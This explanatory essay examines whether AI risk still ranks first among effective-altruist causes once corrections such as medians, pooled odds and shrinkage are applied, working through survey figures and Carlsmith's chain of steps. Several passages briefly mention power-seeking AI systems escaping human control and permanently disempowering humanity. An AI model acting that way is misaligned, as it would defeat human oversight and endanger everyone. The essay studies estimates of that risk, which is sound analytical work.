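# Does AI Risk Still Rank First Among Causes After Methodological Corrections?

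## What the ranking claims and what would overturn it

Cause prioritisation compares the world's problems by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do on each. It developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give money and choose careers where they help others most. They use *cause* to mean a problem that money or work can go to, such as malaria, factory farming or climate change. Since the mid-2010s, many of them have come to rank catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence above every other cause.

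They mainly fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI might cause one if developers build systems more capable than people and then lose control of them, or if a small group uses such systems to take power and keep it.

Many people reject the ranking because they doubt the danger. Other objections concern the arithmetic and apply even if the danger is real. The estimates average over a few extreme outcomes, so perhaps analysts should use medians. Speculative estimates tend to run high, so perhaps analysts should adjust them toward more ordinary values. The usual estimates may also leave out what AI companies spend on safety. Donors fund particular projects, never a whole problem. And most of the supposed benefit goes to people who may never be born. How much any of these corrections weakens the ranking depends on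 what AI is being compared with and how far ahead it was before the correction.

### How a cause gets its score

Nobody can directly observe how much good a dollar does against a disaster that has not happened. Analysts therefore break the quantity into three pieces that they can at least guess at separately. An EA Forum entry on the method traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version in late 2014:

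> good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition and the only dispute is over what values to put into it. Its three factors are called importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the size of the problem. Tractability is how far a given percentage increase in effort would reduce the problem. The equation includes neglectedness because a dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends one million, but adds 1% to the budget of a field that spends a hundred million. People also tend to fund the best opportunities first, so later dollars usually achieve less.

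80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, turned the equation into a scoring system. The scores are logarithmic because causes differ by such large ratios that ordinary scores would be unwieldy. For example, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares annual spending of about $300 billion on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming, a ratio of more than 1,000. Two extra points represent a factor of ten, and one point a factor of about 3.2. Since log(AB) = log A + log B, adding the three scores is equivalent to multiplying the three factors. If two causes' totals differ by *d* points, the higher-scoring cause does 10^(*d*/2) times as much good per dollar as the other.

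The top importance score, 16, goes to a problem whose solution would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. A problem gets 8 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve it completely, and two points fewer for each tenfold drop in the share solved. It gets 6 for neglectedness if direct spending on it is $100 million a year, and 4 if spending is $1 billion a year. Only money intended to solve the problem counts as direct spending. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* introduced this rule because measuring accidental help had proved impractical.

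80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a difference between these totals when it is at least four points, a factor of 100. It treats a difference of three points or fewer, a factor of about 32, as a close call. It also thinks the largest gaps overstate the true differences, since some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another.

The scores concern the marginal dollar, meaning the next one spent. GiveWell (2021), in guidance last updated in November 2025, explains how marginal and average costs differ using an imaginary net distribution in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life saved, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

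The other convention is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, a 10% chance of solving an entire problem scores the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. Health charities mostly offer something close to the certainty, while the benefit of work on AI risk depends almost entirely on chance. This is why people who dislike gambling with charity money often dislike the ranking.

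### Who ranks AI first, and by how much

AI did not rank first in the early tables. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) scored causes relative to one another, from 1 to 5 on each factor. Promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research came first, each with 5 for importance, 4 for tractability and 5 for neglectedness. Global catastrophic risks were grouped in a single row, which scored 4, 2 and 5. Their total was 11, compared with 10 each for global health and ending factory farming, but 80,000 Hours warned readers not to make much of the order.

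By 2016 the scores were much further apart. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that year's scoring of ten areas, in which risks from AI came first and health in the developing world came last. The gap was more than six points, which meant 80,000 Hours rated AI over a thousand times more promising. But this compared AI with a whole field, and 80,000 Hours has pointed out that narrow problems score better than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because it leaves out the less promising parts. A donor can likewise pick only the best health programmes. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours guesses that picking well gives perhaps five times as much impact. That alone would reduce the thousandfold lead to roughly two hundredfold.

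The current list has no scores. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced its order in January 2026, with power-seeking AI systems first and extreme concentration of power, largely a worry about who controls AI, second. Engineered pandemics are third, great power conflict fifth, factory farming sixth, global health eighth and climate change ninth. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) had recently moved factory farming up, placing it among the top problems in the world.

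AI's current lead over other causes is hard to tell, but two claims by 80,000 Hours allow a rough estimate. 80,000 Hours says that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. It also says that the best ways of helping the world's poorest do over 100 times as much good as work on social issues in rich countries. If both claims hold, AI's lead over the best global health work is perhaps tenfold, far less than a thousandfold. 80,000 Hours does not divide the figures this way and might object to it.

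The list warrants some caution. 80,000 Hours decides it partly by consulting domain experts and general advisers "who share our values", according to a passage quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Since April 2025 the organisation has concentrated on AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, so its views on those problems rest mainly on older research. It acknowledges this and says it is "pretty sure" the exact order is wrong in places.

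In the 2024 EA Survey, a poll of people in effective altruism, about 1,850 respondents rated how much of the available resources each cause should get, on a five-step scale from none to top priority. AI risk and global health tied for first. Roughly 70% of respondents rated each of them at or near the top, while 35% gave the highest rating to AI risk, 30% to global health, 21% to animal welfare and 15% to biosecurity. Global health had led clearly in 2015. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement favoured AI risk more, while the less engaged leaned toward global health and climate change.

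The question was about shares of a total, so the tie is not evidence that the two causes do equal good per dollar. Someone may believe that AI should get the largest share and also that the next dollar should go elsewhere, because AI has already received that share.

### Three separate claims

"AI ranks first" can mean at least three things, and a correction may defeat one of them while leaving the others alone.

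**AI ranks first of all causes.** This is the most ambitious version of the claim, and it is hard to defend against the case for helping farmed animals, because a calculation in human lives can't compare the two. Farmed animals are enormously numerous, yet 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending against factory farming at only about $400 million a year. It credits one campaign for cage-free eggs with sparing around a billion hens from cages for about $85 million over ten years, or nearly 12 hens per dollar. Whether that beats reducing AI risk depends on how many hens out of cages are worth one human life, and thoughtful people's answers differ by several orders of magnitude.

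**AI ranks first among catastrophic risks.** The alternatives here are biosecurity (protection against pandemics, especially engineered ones) and preventing nuclear war. Both share AI risk's main advantage as a cause, because pandemics and nuclear war also threaten everyone at once. Biosecurity may also be easier to make progress on. 80,000 Hours calls it unusually solvable and suggests funding routine wastewater sequencing, stockpiles of better protective equipment, and ultraviolet light to sterilise indoor air. It estimates philanthropic funding at about $1 billion a year and total spending against worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion.

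A person can take extinction very seriously and still rank AI third. Anders Sandberg, who has written a good deal on existential risk, did so in an undated blog post, *Best problems to work on?* He put nuclear war first because it seemed more probable than the other current risks, followed by biotechnology and then AI. He added that AI might still come first for research groups able to do something about its neglect. He wrote the post while Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was still open, well before the recent progress in AI, so it is weak evidence of what he would conclude today.

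**AI beats the best global health charities.** This is the easiest claim to test, because the rival has a price. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes, all of which prevent deaths, mostly of young children:

| Programme | Charity | Estimated cost per life saved, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $4,000 |
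| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | New Incentives | $4,500 |
| Insecticide-treated nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 |

GiveWell rates the evidence for three of the programmes as exceptionally strong and the evidence for vitamin A as very strong. No comparable evidence exists for work on AI risk, because no one can run a trial to test whether it prevents an existential catastrophe.

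### The baseline calculation

The corrections are easier to compare when they are applied to a single estimate. The following inputs are all assumptions, chosen to be simple enough to check by hand.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe | 10% |
| Share of that risk that $100 million removes | 0.1%, which is 0.01 percentage points |
| People alive now, all of whom the catastrophe kills | 8.2 billion |
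| Cost of saving a life through a good health charity | $5,000 |
| Future lives that the catastrophe prevents (long-run version only) | 10^16 |

Spending $100 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. One ten-thousandth of 8.2 billion lives is 820,000 expected lives, so AI work costs about $122 per expected life saved. The health charity costs $5,000 per life saved, so AI work does about 41 times as much good per dollar. This multiple is the margin, and it runs from about 29 to about 45 across GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life.

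The figure of 820,000 is an average over possible outcomes. The $100 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody, and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The same amount given to the health charity would fairly reliably save about 20,000 people.

The weakest input is the share of risk that the money removes. 80,000 Hours describes tractability as typically the hardest factor to score, and AI has no past success rate from which to estimate it. The baseline fixes only the combined effect of tractability and neglectedness. If the field were already spending $100 million a year, the assumed grant would double its budget and solve a thousandth of the problem. On the 80,000 Hours scale, that gives 16 for importance, 2 for tractability and 6 for neglectedness, for a total of 24. According to the organisation's conversion table, an extra worker on a problem with that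 total reduces existential risk by 0.00001%, which agrees with the baseline if $100 million pays for a thousand people. The assumptions are therefore at least the kind that the scoring system was built to handle, but they could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Other simplifications are less serious. The baseline treats every existential catastrophe as killing everyone alive, although the term also covers a permanent dictatorship that most people survive. It assumes the catastrophe happens soon enough to kill today's population. It also counts every saved life equally, regardless of age, which slightly favors AI because the health charities mostly save small children, who have most of their years ahead of them.

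The long-run version also counts people who have not been born. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a deliberately oversimplified calculation. At one generation per century, 100 million years would hold a million generations, and ten billion people in each would make 10^16 lives. A one-in-10,000 chance of saving them equals a trillion expected lives. Each expected life then costs a hundredth of a cent, and the margin over the health charity becomes about fifty million.

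Almost nobody who ranks causes professionally uses a margin that large. The scoring rubric at 80,000 Hours treats a cut of one percentage point in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life each year. With 10^16 lives at stake, the same cut would be worth 10^14 whole lives, more than a thousand times what those annual savings would add up to over a century. 80,000 Hours calls its exchange rate extremely uncertain. A similar rate may explain why its 2016 lead for AI was in the thousands rather than the millions, since it would have included future lives at a heavy, unstated discount.

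### How large a correction has to be

Suppose a correction multiplies the estimate for AI by *a* and the estimate for a rival by *r*. The new margin is the old one times *a*/*r*, and AI falls behind the rival if the new margin is below 1. If the correction cuts both estimates by the same factor, *a*/*r* is 1 and the order stays the same, however large the cut. A correction therefore changes the order only if it cuts the estimate for AI by enough more than the rival's to eliminate the margin.

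AI's lead over the health charity is not very hard to overturn. It is a factor of 41, or 3.2 points on the logarithmic scale, barely above what 80,000 Hours treats as a close call. If the rest of the baseline stays the same, the two tie when the assumed AI risk falls from 10% to about 0.24%, or when $100 million removes about 0.0024% of the risk instead of 0.1%. Three corrections that each cut AI's relative standing by a factor of four would also erase the lead, because together they cut it by a factor of 64, provided they reflect separate doubts. The long-run margin is 15.4 points. Overturning it requires a correction that shrinks AI's lead by a factor of tens of millions, which in practice means challenging how much future lives count in the estimate.

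When AI is compared with other catastrophic risks, the number of people at stake cancels out. The ranking then depends on how likely each catastrophe is and what share of each risk the same amount of money would remove. If an extinction-level engineered pandemic were a tenth as likely as an AI catastrophe, biosecurity would match AI safety once $100 million could cut pandemic risk by 1%. Leaving out future generations doesn't change this comparison. Counting AI companies' safety budgets might change it, because that makes AI risk look less neglected without affecting the estimate for pandemics.

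With farmed animals the margin depends on an exchange rate. At the baseline's $122 per human life, and at 12 hens per dollar, AI stays ahead of the cage-free campaign for anyone who thinks one human life outweighs getting about 1,400 hens out of cages. In the long-run version a donor would have to value a single hen's release above some 850 human lives before switching to chickens. (Both figures take the campaign's past average as a guide to what the next dollar would do, which is generous to the hens if the easiest companies have already agreed.)

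80,000 Hours says its ranking depends on its views about transformative AI, extreme risks, future generations and tolerating uncertainty. If someone rejects those views, factory farming and global health rise relative to AI. If they also deny moral concern for animals, global health might come first. But if they reject only the concern for future generations and animals, and still expect transformative AI as soon as 2030, 80,000 Hours thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top because of the danger to people already alive. The baseline's margin of 41 excludes future people, so on the assumed inputs it supports the same conclusion.

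## Using medians in place of means

The baseline uses a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most people's guesses at that chance are small, but a few are very large and pull up the mean. The median, which is the middle guess when they are ranked, doesn't depend on how large those few are. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. AI's margin over the health charity is proportional to the assumed risk, so in this example it is 41 with the mean and about 4 with the median.

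Critics who recommend medians may mean any of three calculations, and a donor can accept one and reject the others. Some would take the median of many experts' probabilities. Some would build a model of the risk, run it on many combinations of inputs and report the median result. Others would judge a safety project by its median outcome.

### The median expert

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its methods *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives their answers to three similar questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". No respondent saw more than one of the three questions.

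| What causes the outcome | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

The outcome in these questions is close to the baseline's definition of an existential catastrophe, so the figures can go into the baseline without adjustment. AI's margin is about 66 with the 2023 mean of 16.2% and about 20 with the median of 5%. Using the median therefore cuts AI's lead by about two-thirds but still leaves it well ahead.

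The medians also depend on how the question is worded. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median answer to the question about control was twice as high as the median for the broader question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment that found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. The 15% response rate is another reason for caution, though it is normal for a survey this large.

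A median can also stay the same while opinion changes. A separate AI Impacts question asks how good or bad human-level AI would be in the long run. The mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in 2023, the same figure that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports from the first survey. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many of them would have to change their answers before the median moved from 5%.

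A much lower median comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Subject experts debated superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The tournament's AI experts had a median of about 3%. Both figures leave out catastrophes that people survive, so they should be somewhat lower than the AI Impacts figures even if everyone agreed about the danger.

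At a risk of 3%, AI beats global health by a factor of about 12. At 0.38%, the factor is about 1.6, and against the cheapest GiveWell programme, at $3,500 per life, it is only 1.1, practically a tie. A donor who trusts superforecasters over AI researchers therefore has a serious reason to doubt that AI beats global health for people alive today, but that reason has little to do with using medians. Moving from the mean to the median among AI researchers divides the risk by about three, while moving from the median researcher to the median superforecaster divides it by about thirteen.

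In other samples, too, the result depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean was 50.5% and the median answer lay between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI risk are not typical, and the median does not correct for this. It limits the influence of a few extreme answers, but much of this audience gave high ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their 10% matches the baseline but is weak support for it, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing and are far from equivalent to independent experts.

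*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), instead asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between 2025 and 2030. If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe is 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. It is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues describe these probabilities as summaries of belief and use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks.

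Replacing the baseline's 10% with 21.5% would be a mistake. The baseline's catastrophe would kill 8,200 times as many people as one that kills a million, and a $100 billion loss might kill nobody. If $100 million removed 0.1% of a 21.5% risk of a million deaths, it would save 215 expected lives at about $465,000 each, far more than a health charity spends per life saved. Some of the catastrophes would be much larger than the threshold, but the 21.5% doesn't separate those that threaten everyone from the rest.

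### A chain of steps and its middle value

The best-known argument for a lower average concerns a model's output. It builds on Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which splits the danger into six steps. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and then multiplied:

> 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He called his numbers subjective and unstable, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his chain of premises. He later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

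Froolow, a health economist writing under a pen name, reworked the chain in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, ran the contest and offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund's central estimate was 15% if someone builds sufficiently advanced AI, and it said an estimate as low as 3% would change its direction. Froolow found ten reviews of Carlsmith's report with their own probabilities, but no competing quantitative model. To get new inputs, Froolow surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the EA Forum, three sites where people often discuss AI risk. The new questions assumed that advanced AI would be invented and separated loss of control from deliberate misuse.

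| Step, given the steps above it | Original estimate | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build the systems affordably by 2070 | 65% | assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | not a step | 62.5% |
| Deployed systems meet situations that lead them to do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
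| The damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 57.0% |
| The outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | about 5% | 18.7% |

Multiplying the survey averages gives an answer close to the Future Fund's, but those averages hide wide disagreement at each step. To include that disagreement in the result, Froolow simulated 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each forecast, the simulation drew one answer to each of the six questions, possibly from different people, and multiplied the answers together.

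About 38% of the synthetic forecasts fell into the lowest band of risk, and about 13% more fell between that band and 3%. Froolow concluded from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Roughly 5% of the forecasts put the risk at 50% or more.

Froolow chose the geometric mean, about 1.6%, as a single summary. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. Froolow applied it to odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and converted the result back into a probability. Like a median, the geometric mean is well below the ordinary mean when a few values are much larger than the others.

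A chain with two steps shows why many forecasts end up low. Suppose that, for each step, half of people give a probability of 10% and half give 90%. Pairing these answers at random yields four equally common products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. A low probability at either step keeps the product low, because the other step can multiply it by at most one. The median and geometric mean of the four products are both 9%. Their ordinary mean is 25%, the same result as averaging each step to 50% and multiplying.

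The same thing happens in Froolow's data. Multiplying the ordinary mean of each step gives 9.74%, and the ordinary mean of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts is 9.65%, so simulating the disagreement barely changed the mean chance of catastrophe. (The 18.7% in the table is higher because Froolow averaged odds there too, and answers near 99% have very high odds.) Nearly all of the fall from about 10% to 1.6% comes from summarising the simulated forecasts with a geometric mean.

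Even the claim that the risk is more likely to be below 3% is shaky, since only about 51% of the synthetic forecasts fell below that figure. Froolow repeated the exercise with only the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, and again with adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In both cases, just 35% to 40% of the forecasts fell below 3%, so the risk was more likely to be above 3%.

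### Two worlds

Froolow took the method from work on alien life. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, such as how many stars have planets and how often life arises. Plausible inputs give a large number, but astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attributed this conflict to treating highly uncertain factors as if their values were known. When they used realistic ranges instead, they found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

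Froolow quotes a coin-flip example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, but an empty sky is no surprise because its probability is one half.

The analogy breaks down because the AI model's output is already a probability. Five billion civilisations is a count, so it doesn't give the chance that we are alone. That chance is the arithmetic mean, across the possible cases, of the probability that no other civilisation exists. The chance of an AI catastrophe is likewise the arithmetic mean of the risks in the possible worlds.

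Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe and the other with a 40% risk. The overall chance of a catastrophe is the average of the two, 20.05%. Their geometric mean is only 2%, or 2.5% if one averages odds as Froolow did. Now imagine 10,000 planets, half of each kind. About five of the safer planets and 2,000 of the dangerous ones would have a catastrophe, roughly ten times the 200 one would expect from a 2% risk.

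Readers of the essay similarly objected that if fair betting odds are those at which a person would happily take either side of a bet, only the arithmetic mean produces them. In Froolow's own distribution, if 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%.

Froolow argued that any single average misleads and that the spread of risks matters more. For example, a shop that stocked trousers only for the average number of legs, slightly under two, would sell none. Froolow also described a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder tells the owner that the risk is 50% if a man named Smith did the wiring and about 1% if he didn't. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it.

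That is good advice for research funders, and Froolow wanted them to spend much more on learning whether the risk is high or low. But an insurer has to set a premium before anyone knows about Smith, and the correct premium is based on the arithmetic mean. A donor ranking causes today likewise has to decide before knowing whether the risk is high or low.

The spread of risks can still change the ranking if money removes a larger share of the risk in some worlds than in others. In the two-worlds example, $100 million that removes 0.1% of the risk in either world has a margin of about 82. But if the dangerous world is dangerous because the problem is hard, the same money might remove only 0.01% of the risk there and 1% in the safer world. The margin would then drop to about 10, because the money would have its largest effect in the world with less risk to remove. Froolow's simulation can't show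 whether this is the case, because respondents' answers don't indicate whether they disagree about a fixed fact or about something that safety work could change.

### What the lower figure does to the margin

If a donor accepts 1.6% anyway, the $100 million saves about 131,000 expected lives at $762 each, and AI's margin over the health charity falls from a factor of 41 to about 6.6. AI stays ahead of the cage-free campaign only for someone who values saving a human life more than getting roughly 9,100 hens out of cages, up from 1,400. The long-run margin falls from about fifty million to eight million, which doesn't change the ranking.

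The same 42 people's answers support several other figures, depending on the order of the steps and the choice of average.

| Calculation | Risk | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average the odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 77 |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 71 |
| Arithmetic mean of the synthetic forecasts | 9.65% | 40 |
| Median of the synthetic forecasts | just under 3% | about 12 |
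| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the odds | 2.3% | 9.4 |
| Average the odds of the synthetic forecasts | 1.6% | 6.6 |

AI stays ahead of the health charity in every row. Froolow didn't claim otherwise, and expected that most safety work that was cost-effective before the essay would still be cost-effective after it.

The gap between 17.3% and 9.65% comes from mixing people's answers. Someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others, and the simulation breaks that link by pairing one person's answer with another's. Froolow acknowledged that the method handles linked steps badly. The method is also sensitive to a few respondents. When Froolow followed a reader's suggestion and removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth at each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%, which gives a margin of about 29.

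Other critics objected to modeling the risk as a chain of steps. Adding a step can only lower the product, and a chain makes catastrophe seem to require that everything go wrong in sequence. One could just as easily list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiplying those probabilities would make survival look unlikely. Froolow tested a version with four steps instead of six and found the geometric mean largely unchanged, but that version still assumed a single chain. The 1.6% also covers only AI that escapes human control, while the baseline's 10% includes people who use AI to seize power, so 1.6% is too low a replacement even if Froolow's method is sound.

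### Combining forecasters who disagree

Geometric means are more defensible for combining several people's estimates of the same quantity. Forecasters who have read the same evidence often err by a multiplicative factor, so one may be ten times too high and another ten times too low. Taking the geometric mean of their odds cancels those two errors, whereas the arithmetic mean is about half the higher figure.

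Working with odds also keeps the answer consistent. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 99%, the geometric mean of their odds gives 50%. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities gives 9.9% for both the event and its opposite, but those two probabilities should add up to 100%. If new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double as well. Lohn recommends a general version of this method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who disagree about the same articles.

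The choice of average can change the margin a great deal. Lohn cites a study in which a group sceptical of AI risk put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. The arithmetic mean is about 12.6%, which gives a margin of 51. Pooling the odds instead gives about 1.8%, and a margin of 7.

The right choice for a donor depends on why the groups disagree. If both groups are interpreting the same evidence with random error, pooling the odds makes sense. If one group understands the world and the other doesn't, and the donor can't tell which, the case resembles the two worlds above and the donor should use the arithmetic mean. As Lohn describes them, the sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly and distrusted arguments with many logical steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. That sounds more like a difference in worldview than random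 error, although disagreements usually involve some of both.

Another weakness of pooling odds is that a single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure zero, regardless of the other answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* notes that AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so anyone pooling them this way must first replace the zeros. Froolow changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. A floor of one in a million would have been just as easy to defend and would have given each 0% answer far more weight.

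One sensible compromise is to pool the forecasters' odds for each uncertain input, run the model over the remaining uncertainty, and take the arithmetic mean of the results. This allows for forecasters' errors without treating a 40% risk in half of all worlds as a 2% risk.

### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, doubts that a single probability can express what experts know about AI. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could, since only two are known to be blank. A person who had to name a probability of rolling a star might say one in three, based on the visible sides. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure Belief and the four-in-six figure Plausibility, and the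 gap between them measures ignorance.

By this reasoning, the concerned group's 25% could reflect strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, or hardly any evidence, split in the same proportion. Lohn shows that the concerned group and the sceptics could even share the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they think there is against it.

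This makes the disagreement easier to understand but doesn't settle a ranking. If the concerned group held that 0.05% Belief, its Plausibility would be 99.85%. Using these two figures in the baseline gives margins of about 0.2 and 409, so AI could be far behind the health charity or far ahead of it. Lohn also admits that the methods for combining experts can give strange and varied results. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, and their combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32% depending on the method and on whether the rest of their confidence counts as ignorance or as evidence of safety. A policymaker can use such a range to decide what to investigate. A donor choosing between AI and malaria still has to weigh the possibilities, which requires something very like a probability.

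### The median result of a project

Projects can also be ranked by the median number of lives they save. In the baseline, the $100 million spent on AI risk almost always saves nobody, so its median is zero. The health charity's median is about 20,000, so it ranks higher however many people an AI catastrophe would kill.

Even a programme that removed the whole 10% risk would have a median benefit of zero, because in nine cases out of ten there would have been no catastrophe to prevent. The same is true of any effort that makes no difference more than half the time, including most work against pandemics and nuclear war. Ranking by medians therefore puts AI behind global health but doesn't rank catastrophic risks against each other. Under the same rule, wearing a seat belt would not be worthwhile, since most people who put one on don't need it on that journey.

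The score also depends on how much a donor funds at once. If a hundred independent medical research projects each have a 10% chance of producing a treatment, the median result for each is zero, but the median result of funding all of them together is about ten treatments. Even malaria nets have a median result of zero if the donation is small enough. At $5,500 per life saved, a $100 donation saves less than a fiftieth of a life in expectation, and most likely saves no one.

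A small malaria donation may have a median effect of zero, but thousands of them bundled together reliably save lives. Bundling doesn't help AI work in the same way, since there is only one future and everyone's donations bear on the same catastrophe. A donor may reasonably dislike staking $100 million on a 1 in 10,000 chance, but the median is a crude way to express that dislike, because it treats a 49% chance of saving everyone the same as no chance. Some published models use a milder rule and discard only the best few per cent of outcomes.

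## Shrinking estimates toward a prior

A donor who averages outcomes correctly can still distrust the estimate that went into the average. AI's margin of 41 over the health charity comes from guessed inputs, and AI risk attracts donors partly because guesses like these come out high. The highest estimate in a comparison is usually high partly by chance. The standard correction, called shrinkage, moves each estimate toward a prior, which is what one would believe about a project's cost-effectiveness before seeing the estimate. Noisier estimates move further.

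With the inputs assumed below, shrinkage removes about nine-tenths of AI's lead when only living people count, and nearly all of its long-run lead. Whether AI also loses first place depends mainly on how often projects turn out far better than the typical project, and nobody has good data on that.

### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem. Its simplest example, which the forum entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, has three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks the highest and believes it will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some faulty simulation results in the paper, but the disappointment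 still got smaller as the true values of the options moved further apart.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be the right decision. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the mistake is to believe the estimate. But if some estimates are much noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate can also be the wrong choice.

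In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated both situations. In the simpler one, 30 charities had true effects centred on zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100, and the estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the top-ranked charity was the best one slightly more than half the time.

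Then titotal made half the charities "speculative" by giving their estimates errors four times as large. The speculative charities were no better or worse on average than the others. A speculative charity now had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative half and funded the charity with the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as one who funded the highest estimate overall.

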